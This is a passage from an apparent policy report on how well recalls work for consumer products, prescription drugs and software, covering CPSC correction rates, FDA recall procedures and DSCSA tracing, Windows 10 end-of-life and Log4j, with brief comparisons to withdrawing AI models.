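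CPSC's *Product Registration Cards* (2016), a report to Congress on whether the cards work, surveyed 37 firms that had recalled such products. Sixteen replied, with details of 21 recalls covering more than two million items. In the 18 recalls where some or all of the items had come with a card, an average of 13% of buyers had registered, with a range of 1% to 45%.

Many firms had better sources than the cards. In the twelve recalls where every item came with a card, 12% of buyers registered on average, but firms tried to contact 34% of buyers directly, because they also had sales records and notes from customer-service calls. Three other recalls involved items too old to have cards. In one, the firm could contact every buyer using its sales database, and in another it couldn't contact anyone. Some firms told CPSC that the cards weren't useful at all, and others complained that they couldn't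 read the handwriting.

On average, firms corrected 33% of the items in these 21 recalls. Since so few buyers had registered, many of the corrected items must have belonged to people who hadn't. The 33% can't be compared directly with the 6% from the larger analysis, because it isn't weighted by the size of each recall and firms with good results may have been more likely to answer. Parents may also take more trouble over a dangerous crib than over a dangerous lamp.

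Firms suggested registering the product at purchase or letting parents scan a code with their phones. Registration at purchase looks more promising because it doesn't depend on a parent remembering to post a card.

### The Galaxy Note 7

Samsung's 2016 recall of the Galaxy Note 7 phone was far more successful than most. Batteries had caught fire, including some in Samsung's replacement phones, and by October the US recall covered about 1.9 million devices. Most owners had an account with a phone company, which could text them on the recalled phone itself.

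In early November Samsung announced that owners had exchanged or returned nearly 85% of the phones, and that a software update would stop the rest from charging beyond 60%. In December it put the figure at more than 93% and announced another update, which would stop the remaining phones from charging at all.

Owners had returned 85% of the phones before the update that limited charging to 60%, so the updates can't explain those returns. The phone was expensive, its owners were easy to contact, the fires were in the news for weeks, and US authorities had banned it from aircraft. The updates mattered for the owners who had kept their phones anyway. The charging limit was meant to make those phones less dangerous, and the December update gave owners little reason to keep them because it would soon make them useless.

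It also took the decision away from them, which can itself cause harm. The phone company Verizon at first refused to distribute the December update because it worried about customers who had no other phone to use in an emergency over the holidays.

### Are the missing products in the bin?

Chuck Samuels, a lawyer at the 2017 workshop, told CPSC that it had been measuring recalls wrongly for decades. The agency compares the number of corrected products with the number that firms distributed. In his view, it should look at the products people still use, and account for owners who throw a product away, repair it themselves or use it more carefully. GAO makes a similar point about toys from fast-food meals. A parent who hears about a recall and throws the toy away has removed the danger, but that toy still counts as uncorrected in the correction rate.

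Disposal affects the rate in two different ways. Products that people threw away before the recall shouldn't be in the total, and products that people threw away because of the recall should count as successes. A fairer rate would be:

share dealt with = (corrected + discarded because of the recall) ÷ (sold to consumers − discarded before the recall)

Suppose consumers bought 1,000 mugs and the firm corrected 60, which is 6%. If people had already thrown away 300 before the recall and threw away another 100 because of it, the fairer rate is 160 ÷ 700, or about 23%. That is almost four times as high, although 540 dangerous mugs are still in use. (These numbers are invented, because CPSC doesn't know how many products people discard.)

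The objection also weakens the comparison with cars, because the completion rate for cars already excludes cars that makers report as scrapped. But earlier disposals can't explain the whole gap. For the 6% to match the 61% for cars, consumers would have to have thrown away about nine tenths of all recalled products before the recall. That is plausible for old toys, but not for products that were on sale until the day of the recall.

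Accidents after recalls also show that some of the missing products are still in use. *Safe at Home in 2025?* (Murray, 2025), a report for the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, describes a 2009 recall of about 200,000 electric ranges that could turn themselves on. The ranges had cost between $1,000 and $2,500, and the maker, Electrolux, offered a repair or, failing that, $50 towards a new one. Over the next 15 years, Electrolux received 212 more complaints, including reports of 14 fires and eight burn injuries. Few owners probably threw away a working range because of a recall notice.

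In another of Murray's cases, Essential Medical Supply recalled about 272,000 bed rails in 2021 because a person could get trapped in them and suffocate. It gave no refunds for the older ones and told their owners to throw them away. Owners who did so would not appear in the correction rate. But two more people died, in 2022 and 2023, after getting trapped in rails that were still on their beds. CPSC (2026) announced that someone had also died after a 2025 recall of Casely power banks. Such cases show that dangerous products remain in use after a recall, but not how many.

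The correction rate can also be too high. When the remedy is a repair kit, CPSC counts the kits that consumers request and doesn't know how many they install. Some repairs also fail. After Black+Decker recalled garment steamers that sprayed hot water, it received 317 more complaints, 94 of them about steamers it had already repaired or redesigned. Nancy Cowles, of the child-safety group Kids in Danger, said at the workshop that the analysis would miss some of the worst results because it covered only closed cases, and CPSC may keep a recall open when few people have responded. Cave replied that the open cases would eventually close too, but agreed that they might be the difficult ones.

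Barb White, of the retailer Target, said that her company considers a recall effective if no further incidents occur. Cowles pointed out that some recalls begin before anyone has been hurt, so they would pass this test even if nobody returned anything. Many recalls are now like that. *An Analysis of Consumer Product Recalls in 2025* (Mays, 2026) counts 208 recalls that year of products that broke federal rules, with only two minor injuries reported among them.

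GAO recommended that CPSC add other measures, such as how many buyers a firm contacted directly, and the agency supported the idea. These measures would help show where a recall failed, but not what happened to the products. To find that out, CPSC could have firms ask a sample of known buyers whether they still use the product. Until someone does this, the objection is a good reason to treat 6% as an underestimate, especially for cheap goods, but not to believe that most of the danger is gone.

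### Sellers nobody can find

The recall procedure depends on a firm willing to take part. If CPSC can't find the seller, or the seller refuses, the agency can publish a warning on its own, naming the product and telling people to stop using it.

These unilateral warnings used to be rare. Murray counts none in 2018, one in 2019 and three in 2020, then 38 in 2023 and 63 in 2024. (ConsumerAffairs' *Product-safety warnings surged in 2024* has slightly different numbers.) For 2025, Mays counts 422 recalls and calculates that there would have been 541 if every firm named in a warning had cooperated, which implies about 119 warnings. Moraru (2026), in *Consumer Product Recalls 2026*, counts 371 CPSC notices up to 25 November 2026, but it isn't clear whether that total includes warnings, so we can't tell from it whether warnings have become less common.

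Some of the increase reflects a policy change. Peter Feldman, now CPSC's acting chairman, had argued for years that the agency should issue more warnings because they reach the public sooner than negotiated recalls do. But Feldman also told Murray that Chinese makers of illegal goods are usually "unreachable, unfindable, or uncooperative". Of the 63 products in the 2024 warnings, 42 had a Chinese company as the maker, exporter or responsible party, and 59 were sold only online.

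A warning comes with no remedy, as the Consumer Federation of America (2025) complains, so an owner who reads it is expected to throw the product away and accept the loss. There is also no corrective action plan, so there are no monthly reports from which to calculate a correction rate.

Sometimes a warning pushes the seller into a recall. In July 2024, after 32 reports of fires and similar incidents, CPSC warned about battery chargers made by a Shenzhen company that hadn't answered its requests. Five months later the company agreed to recall 34,600 of them and pay refunds. But in three of the 2024 recalls, according to Murray, the company agreed to a remedy and then broke its promise.

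CPSC can also ask online marketplaces to remove a product. CPSC (2026) reports sending more than 88,250 of these takedown notices in 2025, about 50% more than the year before. Like removing an AI model from a hub, a takedown only stops new supply from one place. The figure counts notices, not products, so we can't tell from it how many sellers came back with a new listing.

A dangerous product is harder to recall when it is sold under several names. In 2024 CPSC warned about infant loungers sold under five brands (Mamibaby, Yoocaa, DHZJM, Cosy Nation and Hyhuudth) after five babies had died in loungers from three of those brands. CPSC confirmed that one Chinese manufacturer had made the loungers for at least three of the brands and believed it had made them for all five. A parent who searched for a warning about one brand might not have realised that it applied to another, and a marketplace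 that removed one listing could have left the same lounger on sale under another name.

Ordinary shops can also let recalled goods back into circulation. CPSC's *Walmart Reannounces Recall of Mainstays Nine-Drawer Fabric Dressers* concerns dressers that could tip over onto a child. Walmart distributed some of them after the recall, and they reached consumers through liquidators, which buy unwanted stock.

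When a seller disappears, the marketplace may still know who bought the product and where it went. After the warning about the infant loungers, Amazon agreed to contact customers even though the manufacturer had refused a recall. CPSC wants marketplaces to be legally required to do this. In 2021 it sued Amazon over products that other companies sold through its site, including nearly 400,000 hair dryers without protection against electric shock and 24,000 carbon monoxide detectors that failed to sound an alarm. Amazon argued that it was only a logistics provider, but in 2024 the agency decided that Amazon was a distributor and therefore responsible. In January 2025 CPSC ordered Amazon to notify the buyers and offer them a refund or another incentive to return or destroy the products. Amazon got the order put on hold and, that March, sued the agency.

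## How are dangerous drugs pulled back?

A prescription drug passes through several licensed businesses on its way to a patient, so the drugmaker can usually trace the sellers. The maker knows which wholesalers bought the drug, the wholesalers know which pharmacies they supplied, and the pharmacies know which patients received it.

People use "recall" for two acts. If a factory contaminates a batch of tablets, the maker recalls the faulty lots and the drug stays on the market. If a drug does more harm than good even when the factory makes it perfectly, the maker or the regulator withdraws the whole drug. (Neither is usually what the FDA means by a "market withdrawal".) Only a lot recall depends on telling good packages from bad ones, because when a whole drug is withdrawn, every package has the same problem.

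### Recalling a faulty lot

The FDA puts each recall into one of three classes according to how dangerous the product is. The class influences the recall's depth, or how far down the supply chain it goes.

| Class | Danger | Usual depth |
|---|---|---|
| I | A reasonable probability of serious harm or death | Patient |
| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm | Pharmacy |
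| III | Harm is unlikely | Wholesaler |

The Code of Federal Regulations defines the recall classes, and FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* gives the usual depths but allows exceptions. The regulation on recall strategy, which FindLaw reproduces, lists other factors, including how easily people can identify the product, whether a user would notice the defect, how much of the product is still unused, and whether patients can get an essential medicine elsewhere. The maker can start the recall without waiting for the FDA to review its strategy.

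The maker first notifies its direct customers, who are mostly wholesalers, large pharmacy chains and hospitals. Under eCFR's *Recall communications*, the notice should identify the lots, explain the hazard, tell the customer what to do with the drug and include an easy way to reply. It can't include promotional material. For class I and II recalls, the letter and the envelope should be marked "urgent".

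A wholesaler that has already resold the drug must then notify its own customers, which the FDA calls a sub-recall. This works only if the drug is still the same product. According to the FDA's *Investigations Operations Manual 2022*, a customer who repackages the drug, relabels it to hide the original lot number or uses it as an ingredient has made a new product, which may need its own recall. A derivative of an AI model raises a similar problem.

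FDA's *Product Recalls, Including Removals and Corrections* (2020) advises makers to notify only the customers who received the recalled lots, if the makers' records allow it. Notifying every customer is simpler, but many already get hundreds of irrelevant notices a year.

The recall strategy also sets how many consignees (the businesses that received the drug) the maker will check on afterwards. These effectiveness checks confirm that a consignee got the notice and acted on it. The maker normally does them itself, by visit, phone or letter. As an illustration, suppose 2,000 pharmacies received a faulty lot:

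| Level | Share of consignees checked | Pharmacies checked |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 2,000 |
| B | More than 10% but less than 100% | 201 to 1,999 |
| C | 10% | 200 |
| D | 2% | 40 |
| E | None | 0 |

Lower-level checks can show whether a recall is broadly working, but they can't find every pharmacy that ignored it. If 100 of the 2,000 pharmacies ignored the recall, a random level D check would find two of them on average, and about one time in eight it would find none.

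Makers also send the FDA status reports, generally every two to four weeks, until the agency ends the recall. Carmakers report quarterly. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the drug reports should include the results of the effectiveness checks as well as the counts of notices, replies and units.

### What happens to the notices

In 2019, a group of drugmakers, wholesalers, pharmacies and hospitals spent six months studying how recalls worked in practice. Their report, FDA's *DSCSA 2023 Traceability with Blockchain / Distributed Ledgers and Digital Recalls Network Pilots* (2020), describes a slow, manual process that often leaves significant amounts of recalled product in the supply chain. The group had a reason to emphasize these faults because it wanted to replace the process with a digital network, but its members included Pfizer, McKesson and CVS Health, which run recalls themselves.

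The maker, or a contractor that handles returns, typically sends a recall letter and a reply card by courier. The letter may go to a pharmacy chain's central warehouse after the drug has moved to a shop. It may also reach the right building but not the person in charge of recalls. Wholesalers often couldn't tell which customers had received the affected lots, so they sometimes notified pharmacies that had never stocked them. Two wholesalers might send the same pharmacy different instructions for the same recall.

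A pharmacy or hospital group typically had 20 to 30 drug recalls under way at once. Many inventory records didn't include lot numbers, so staff searched the shelves by hand, and hospital staff also had to check operating rooms and procedure carts. Many pharmacies and hospitals removed every lot of a recalled drug, which is safe when lot numbers are missing but wastes good medicine and can contribute to shortages.

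The reply cards were hard to interpret. Some businesses returned the card to acknowledge the letter, and others to confirm that they had removed the drug. Some didn't return it because they had none of the drug, and others sent the drug back without the card. A maker that counted cards could therefore overestimate or underestimate how well its recall had worked.

### What the FDA can order

For most drugs, the FDA can request a recall but can't order one. It can order recalls of food, medical devices and tobacco products, among other things. The main medicines it can order recalled are biological products, such as vaccines, and controlled substances, which are drugs, such as opioids, that the law restricts because people may misuse them.

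The power over controlled substances dates from October 2018. Under the U.S. Code, the FDA can use it if there is a reasonable probability that the drug would cause serious harm or death. It works in steps:

1. The FDA gives the company a chance to consult with it.
2. It orders manufacturers, importers, distributors or pharmacists to stop distributing the drug immediately.
3. It offers them an informal hearing, which must take place within ten days of the order.
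4. It then cancels the order, extends it, or changes it to require a recall.

The FDA may not order a recall if taking the drug away would be more dangerous than leaving it in use. A patient who suddenly stops a treatment can be worse off than one who takes a slightly faulty version.

For an ordinary drug, the FDA normally tries informal discussions first. It reserves formal recall requests for urgent cases, and generally has enough evidence to take legal action before it makes one. Under the manual, staff should prepare two public statements, one in case the company recalls the drug and one in case it refuses. If the company refuses, the FDA can ask a court to have the product seized. But FindLaw's *Recall policy*, another part of the federal rules, describes recalls as generally better than seizure when a company has distributed many lots widely.

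A request therefore carries a good deal of weight, but FDA officials have described their lack of power to order most drug recalls as a limit on what they can do. According to *FDA official laments to Congress that drug recall decisions rely on foreign*, an account of a House hearing by the campaign group Coalition for Prosperous America, Representative Frank Pallone asked why the FDA couldn't order recalls after contaminated eye drops from India had blinded people. Patrizia Cavazzoni, who then ran the FDA's drug centre, replied that the agency didn't have the authority. The *Protecting Americans from Unsafe Drugs Act of 2026*, a bill that Representative Maxine Dexter introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in March 2026, would extend the FDA's power to order recalls of controlled substances to all drugs.

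### A number on every package

Several of the problems in the 2019 study came from not knowing where each lot had gone. The Drug Supply Chain Security Act (DSCSA), which became law in November 2013, should help by requiring a serial number on each saleable package of most prescription drugs (serialization).

According to FDA (2021), the package's product identifier has four parts: the National Drug Code (which identifies the drug), a unique serial number, the lot number and the expiration date. People and machines must both be able to read it.

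When a wholesaler sells a package to a pharmacy, it must also send transaction information and a transaction statement. According to FDA's *DSCSA Webinar October 2021* (2021), the transaction information includes the drug's name and strength, its lot number, the dates, and the names and addresses of the buyer and seller. In the transaction statement, the seller declares that it is authorised to trade and bought the drug from an authorised business. In the final stage of the law, the transaction information must identify each package, not just its lot.

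The Partnership for DSCSA Governance (2021), an industry body, divides the final stage into three systems. Companies use the first to exchange these records electronically. If a company doubts a package, it can use the second to check the package's identifier against the manufacturer's records. The third is used to trace a package back through its sales to the manufacturer. Anyone who wants a package's history has to collect it from the businesses that handled it, because there is no central register like the one for cars.

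Connecting thousands of companies' systems took longer than Congress had planned. The original deadline was November 2023, but the FDA allowed another year. It then exempted companies that were still having trouble exchanging data, as long as they had set up data connections with their immediate trading partners or documented their efforts to do so. It also exempted small pharmacies, whether or not they had tried to connect.

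| Business | Exemption ended or will end |
|---|---|
| Manufacturers and repackagers | 27 May 2025 |
| Wholesalers | 27 August 2025 |
| Pharmacies and other dispensers with more than 25 full-time employees | 27 November 2025 |
| Smaller dispensers | 27 November 2027 |

The first three dates come from FDA's *Waivers and Exemptions Beyond the Stabilization Period*. The last comes from FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act*, which counts only pharmacists and pharmacy technicians towards the limit of 25. The small pharmacies' exemption was due to end in November 2026, but in August the FDA extended it by a year (Becker's Hospital Review, *FDA extends pharmacy drug-tracking exemptions through 2027*). Pharmaceutical Commerce (2026) explains that small pharmacies have fewer resources to build or adopt the systems they need.

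By December 2026, package-level tracing was compulsory for manufacturers, wholesalers and larger pharmacies, except those with their own waivers. A wholesaler that links its recall notices to these records should now be able to notify only the pharmacies that bought an affected package. But the 2019 study found that recall notices weren't closely linked to tracing records even for lot numbers, so the new records alone won't make recalls more precise.

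### Where the trail ends

The tracing law covers sales between businesses but not a pharmacist filling a patient's prescription, which is where the lot number is usually lost. Participants in the FDA pilot found that pharmacies' dispensing records generally don't contain lot numbers and sometimes lack the National Drug Code too. American pharmacists often count tablets from a large stock bottle into a smaller one, so the patient may not be able to find the lot number either.

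Suppose a pharmacy has given a drug to 600 patients in the past two months, and 60 of them got tablets from a bad lot. The pharmacy has the names and phone numbers of all 600 but can't tell which 60 are affected. This is the opposite of the problem with a kettle, which has its batch number on the base but usually no record of who owns it.

The pharmacy can still contact all 600 patients, and the pilot found that pharmacies often contact more patients than necessary. This should reach the 60 who need the warning, but it also alarms the other 540. Patients may not know whether to ask the pharmacy, the doctor or the maker, and some may stop taking a safe medicine. Recording the lot number with each prescription would avoid most of these problems, though a pharmacist who fills one prescription from two stock bottles would have to record both lot numbers.

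### Vioxx and Makena

Missing lot numbers don't matter when a whole drug is withdrawn, because every patient on the drug is affected and the pharmacy knows who they are. The hard part is deciding to withdraw it, and two well-known cases show how much depends on whether the maker agrees.

Merck's painkiller Vioxx came onto the US market in 1999. In 2000, a trial found more heart attacks in patients taking Vioxx than in those taking naproxen, another painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen might be protecting the heart, and the FDA added information about the risk to Vioxx's label in 2002. A later trial tested whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the colon. It compared the drug with a placebo, so naproxen could not explain any difference in heart problems. Among about 2,600 patients, 46 on Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 26 on the placebo.

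In September 2004, the trial's safety monitors recommended stopping it. Merck told the FDA on 28 September that it would withdraw Vioxx, and announced this worldwide two days later. The company told patients to talk to their doctors about alternatives, took back stock from its customers, and offered refunds for unused tablets. About two million people were taking the drug at the time.

Merck withdrew Vioxx itself, so the FDA didn't have to revoke its approval. In February 2005, the agency's advisers voted 17 to 15 that the balance of risks and benefits supported selling the drug, but Merck never brought it back. Only about a week passed between the monitors' recommendation and Merck's announcement of the withdrawal. But the first worrying trial result had come four years earlier, and millions of people had taken the drug in the meantime.

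Makena was an injection to prevent premature birth. The FDA approved it in February 2011 under accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug on early evidence if it runs another trial to confirm that the drug works. Makena's confirmatory trial, with about 1,700 women, found no benefit. In October 2019, the FDA's advisers voted 9 to 7 in favour of withdrawing the drug.

The rest of the process took three and a half years:

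- In October 2020, the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing the approval. The maker asked for a hearing.
- The hearing took place in October 2022. Covis, which by then owned Makena, argued that most women in the second trial had a lower risk of premature birth than those in the first, and that the drug might still help women at high risk. The advisers voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal.
- In March 2023, Covis offered to withdraw Makena voluntarily but wanted time to wind down, so that women already on the drug could finish their treatment.
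- On 6 April 2023, the FDA withdrew the approval of Makena and its generic versions, with immediate effect.

Doctors could prescribe Makena throughout the dispute. Covis's argument about the two trials wasn't unreasonable, and the first advisory vote was close, so some of the delay was needed to give the company a fair hearing. In December 2022, Congress created a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs with accelerated approval.

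The FDA's decision made it illegal to distribute Makena across state lines but didn't remove the vials that clinics already had. The maker of Vioxx made a single decision to stop supply and take back stock. The two cases aren't entirely comparable, because the evidence against Vioxx was that it caused heart attacks, while the main problem with Makena was that it didn't seem to work. A maker has more reason to act quickly on evidence of harm, especially because patients may sue.

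### Why drugs eventually disappear

Drug recalls have some advantages over recalls of household goods. Businesses in the drug supply chain need licences, and a pharmacy that keeps selling a withdrawn drug risks losing its licence. The pharmacy also has little reason to keep a recalled drug if the maker will credit it for the stock. Consumers don't risk a licence by ignoring a toaster recall, and CPSC's analysis suggests that firms correct only about 6% of the recalled products that consumers already have.

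Patients who take a tablet every day also need a new supply every month or so. The pharmacist can refuse to provide it, which works even if the patient never reads a recall notice.

Suppose 3,000 patients take one tablet a day from bottles of 30, and every pharmacy stops dispensing the drug today. If their refill dates are evenly spread, they have an average of 15 tablets left each, or 45,000 in total. After ten days, 1,000 patients have run out and 20,000 tablets remain. After 30 days none remain, even if nobody has returned any. With bottles of 90, this takes 90 days.

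But the patients in this example have swallowed all 45,000 tablets. Whether that matters depends on the danger. Refusing refills prevents most of the future harm if the risk comes from taking a drug for months. But if a single contaminated tablet could kill someone, the recall has to reach patients before they take the next one.

People are also slow to use up drugs they take only occasionally. A packet of painkillers or an emergency injector can sit in a cupboard for years, and people can still use it after it expires. For this reason, FDA tells companies in *Initiation of Voluntary Recalls Under 21 CFR Part 7, Subpart C* (2022) to keep distribution records for longer than a product's shelf life and expected use.

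It is harder to say how completely a recalled drug leaves use. Participants in the FDA pilot reported that a recall notice could take from a few days to a couple of weeks to move through a pharmacy organisation or hospital system, and that returning the product could take three to six months. These are estimates from companies in the supply chain, and they don't measure what share of the drug is removed. Slow returns may matter less than they seem to, because a pharmacy can take a drug off the shelf months before anyone destroys it.

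The makers' counts don't show what happened to patients' tablets either. A pharmacy may send back its stock once, then destroy anything patients bring in later and not report it to the maker. Tablets that patients have taken or thrown away don't appear as returns, so a low return rate is as ambiguous as a low correction rate for household goods. Prescription records could help, because they show roughly how many tablets patients could still have.

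Model hubs and cloud hosts might be able to do some of what pharmacies do for drugs, but they couldn't rely on users running out and needing more, because running a model file doesn't use it up.

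## What does a software end-of-life notice achieve?

Running a program doesn't use it up, but many programs depend on a steady supply of fixes, mostly for security holes. An end-of-life notice announces the date, called the program's end of life, when the maker will stop supplying them.

A software end-of-life notice ends the maker's commitment to fix faults found later, but it doesn't retrieve or disable any copies. It doesn't have to involve a particular fault, whereas a recall starts with a known one and commits the maker to a remedy. Microsoft, for example, stopped supporting Windows 10 on 14 October 2025. According to Microsoft's *Windows 10 support has ended on October 14, 2025*, computers with Windows 10 still work, but the company no longer provides technical help, updates or security fixes for them.

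Software becomes more dangerous to use after its end-of-life notice. When Microsoft fixes a security flaw in Windows 11, Windows 10 may have the same flaw, and attackers can study the fix to find it.

The notice leaves most of the work to the owner. Microsoft recommends moving to Windows 11, which is free but runs only on fairly recent hardware. It suggests that people with older PCs buy a new one or enrol in a programme of extended updates. In its guidance for businesses, Microsoft advises organisations to list their devices and identify those with unsupported systems, a search that the maker carries out in a vehicle recall.

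### How an update channel works

Microsoft delivers its fixes through an update channel. The details vary between products, but most channels work roughly like this:

1. The installed program contacts the maker's server, often once a day, and reports its version.
2. The server replies with any updates that apply to that version.
3. The program downloads the update and checks its digital signature. The maker creates the signature with a secret key, and the program uses a matching public key to confirm that the file came from the maker and that nobody has altered it.
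4. The program installs the update, sometimes after a restart.
5. The next time it contacts the server, it reports the new version or an error.

Because the machine makes contact by itself, an over-the-air vehicle recall can reach nine in ten cars within days.

A maker can also use the update channel to remove software. In October 2025, attackers were exploiting a flaw in a modem driver that had come with Windows for two decades. According to Krebs on Security (2025), Microsoft responded by removing the driver from Windows completely. People who still had such a modem could no longer use it.

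The reports in steps 1 and 5 let the maker count only the machines that contact its server. Suppose a maker has sold a million copies of a program. This month 900,000 of them contacted the server, and 880,000 of those had the new version. If the other 100,000 copies are all still in use without the fix, the maker has fixed 88% of the copies in use. If they were all on computers that have been scrapped, it has fixed 880,000 of 900,000, or about 98%. The true figure is somewhere in between, and the maker can't find it from the server's records alone.

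An update channel can spread a fault as quickly as a fix. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than 90 minutes, but many of the crashed computers couldn't start properly and download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Checking an update's signature doesn't prevent this kind of accident, because the faulty update came from CrowdStrike itself.

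### Windows 10 after the deadline

The end of support for Windows 10 didn't break its update channel. Microsoft still uses it to send security fixes to PCs in its Extended Security Updates programme, which Microsoft describes as a paid option. In practice, many home users can avoid paying:

| Who | Terms | Fixes until |
|---|---|---|
| Home users in most countries | Sync the PC to Windows Backup, redeem 1,000 Microsoft Rewards points or pay about $30 | 12 October 2027 |
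| Home users in the European Economic Area | Free with a Microsoft account | 12 October 2027 |
| Organisations | $61 per PC for the first year, with the price doubling each year | October 2028 |

Licensing School's *Windows 10 ESUs for consumers* gives the terms for home users, but it predates a change to the end date. *Microsoft keeps Windows 10 alive longer* (Okemwa, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Microsoft had extended the consumer programme from October 2026 to October 2027. An organisation that buys extended security updates for a PC for all three years pays $61 + $122 + $244 = $427, which is enough to buy a cheap new PC.

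Owners have to enrol, so the programme again depends on their compliance. Microsoft could technically send the same fixes to every Windows 10 PC that still contacts its servers. It has made exceptions for old systems before, as in May 2017, when it published a fix for Windows XP during the WannaCry attack, three years after ending support.

In the latest count, for October 2026, Windows 10 still ran on 25.2% of Windows desktops worldwide, compared with 74.2% for Windows 11. WinFuture's *Windows 11 legt unaufhaltsam zu* (2026) takes these figures from Statcounter, a web analytics company. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Statcounter has tracking code on more than a million websites and analyses the operating system behind each page view.

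This method measures browsing, so it counts a PC many times if someone browses on it all day and misses one that controls a hospital scanner and never opens a web page. The results also fluctuate. Windows 10's share was 42.7% in November 2025, according to TechRadar's *Windows 11 still can't topple its older sibling*, and 26.3% in February 2026, according to Windows Report's *Windows 11 Market Share Explodes to 72.78% in February 2026*. By August it was back at about 30%, judging by the monthly change in WinFuture's *Windows 10 fällt auf historisches Tief* (2026). It is unlikely that so many people went back to an unsupported system, so differences of a few points probably mean little.

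Lansweeper, which sells software for keeping track of an organisation's computers, found Windows 10 on 16.9% of the Windows PCs in a sample from tens of thousands of customer sites (Libeer, 2026, *Windows 10 Holdouts Carry Three Times the Risk of Windows 11*). Organisations that pay for such software are probably better than most at replacing old systems. Among consumers, Lansweeper's figure is 23%, according to Computer Weekly. In May 2026 the PC maker HP told investors it estimated that at least three in ten HP computers in use had Windows 10 (Windows Latest, 2026).

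A plausible range is therefore between a sixth and a quarter of all Windows PCs. Microsoft has said that more than 1.4 billion Windows devices are active, so that would be roughly 240 to 350 million machines. Some of them are in the extended programme and still get fixes, so fewer are unprotected.

The notice still seems to have had a large effect. Windows 10 had a share of about 50% in Lansweeper's data in mid-2025, according to PCWPlus' *Még mindig nagyon sokan használnak Windows 10-et*. By falling to 16.9%, it lost about two thirds of that share in a year, which is similar to the proportion of recalled cars that makers repair in fifteen months. But the deadline can't explain the whole fall, because new PCs come with Windows 11 and businesses replace their computers every few years even without a notice.

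The remaining Windows 10 PCs will be harder to migrate. Many don't meet the hardware requirements for Windows 11, and WinFuture reports that PC sales in the third quarter of 2026 were more than 20% lower than a year earlier. Lansweeper's Esben Dochy told Computer Weekly that the cost of new hardware is hardest on small firms, which can't buy in bulk and often have no IT staff. Lansweeper also finds that Windows 10 is most concentrated in industries where the operating system is part of a long-lived, certified machine that is difficult to upgrade.

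Other owners prefer Windows 10. In a poll of Windows Central readers, 68% said they would stay with it through 2027. People who answer such polls tend to have strong opinions about operating systems, so the share among all users is probably lower.

The extension makes these PCs safer but also gives their owners less reason to leave Windows 10. Price may still lead some of them to switch. *Users are finally switching over to Windows 11* (Hale, 2026) attributes the recent switching mainly to the rising cost of staying on Windows 10. That makes sense for organisations, whose price has just doubled, but not for the many home users who get the updates free.

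The danger to the old PCs is also hard to estimate. Lansweeper, which sells tools for finding vulnerabilities, counts an average of 1,903 known vulnerabilities on a Windows 10 device and 652 on a Windows 11 device. Attackers never use most vulnerabilities, so a device with three times as many isn't necessarily three times as likely to be attacked. But the gap in vulnerability counts should widen as Microsoft fixes more holes only in Windows 11.

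### Log4j, a component without a channel

Unlike Microsoft, which has a connection to most copies of Windows, the maker of a component that other programmers build into their software usually has no connection to the copies.

Log4j is a free component that programs written in Java use to log what they do. Volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit, maintain it. In December 2021 the public learned of a flaw in it called Log4Shell. If a program logged text in a certain format, Log4j would look up an internet address in the text and could then download and run code from that address. An attacker only had to get the text into a log, for example by typing it into a login form or a game's chat window.

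Apache released a fix within days, but it was incomplete, so three more followed that month. Getting them installed was harder, because Apache didn't know who used Log4j. Anyone could download it without registering, put it inside another program and give that program to other people. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and security experts, found in 2022 that there was no customer list for Log4j, or even a list of the products that contained it.

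Many programmers didn't know they were using it either. Developers often build a package (a reusable piece of software) from other packages, which contain further packages. *Understanding the Impact of Apache Log4j Vulnerability* (2021), by James Wetter and Nicky Ringland of Google, found that more than 35,000 packages in Maven Central, the main public library of Java packages, depended on the affected code. That was over 8% of the library. In more than 80% of these packages, the flaw was more than one level down, and in most it was at least five levels down.

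Each level can delay the fix. If Log4j is five levels down, the developers of the package just above it have to adopt the new version and release an update, then the developers of the next package have to adopt that update, and so on up to the finished product. Suppose 80% of developers at each level do this within a year. The share of finished products with the fix is then:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

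Only a third of the products are safe, even though 80% of the developers at every level updated their software. The 80% is an invented figure, and real delays vary. The developer of the finished product can often avoid waiting for the others by setting the build software to use the new Log4j directly, but only if that developer knows the product contains Log4j.

Sonatype, which runs Maven Central, reported in December 2025 that about 13% of that year's Log4j downloads, roughly 40 million out of nearly 300 million, were of vulnerable versions. The flaw had been disclosed four years earlier, and a safe version had been available for free the whole time.

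These download figures are a poor guide to how many vulnerable programs are in use. Automated systems may download the same component every time they rebuild a program, so one neglected project can account for thousands of downloads. But a company can also download a flawed version once, store it and build it into hundreds of products. Some downloads are harmless, such as those by researchers testing a security tool. The figures do show that old versions are still going into new builds, so the seventh recall condition, an end to new supply, is not met.

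Maven Central could stop supplying the flawed versions, but it generally doesn't remove packages after publication because developers rely on being able to rebuild a program from exactly the same parts. In 2016 a programmer removed an eleven-line package called left-pad from npm, a similar repository for JavaScript, and builds of other people's software failed around the world. Removing the old Log4j versions would break many builds too, though developers would also learn from the failures that they had a problem. Removal wouldn't fix programs that already contained the flaw.

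The Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for many years, perhaps a decade or longer.

### Inventories of components

In the first days after the disclosure, most organisations were mainly trying to find out where they had Log4j. One US cabinet department told the Board it had spent 33,000 hours on its response. A hospital that used 400 programs might have had to ask each supplier and wait for an answer, and some of those suppliers would have had to ask their own suppliers.

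One proposal was that every program should come with a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of its components. President Biden's executive order on cybersecurity had already called for such lists in May 2021, after attackers hid malicious code in updates from the software company SolarWinds. That July, the NTIA published the minimum contents of an SBOM, which include each component's supplier, name, version and relationship to the others. Log4Shell then made the proposal much more urgent, and the Board recommended better tools for making and using the lists.

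An SBOM lists the components in a program, much as a factory's log records the parts in its kettles. If the hospital has an SBOM for each of its 400 programs, it can search them for Log4j in minutes and contact only the suppliers whose programs contain a flawed version. It can also switch off the most exposed of these programs while it waits for a fix.

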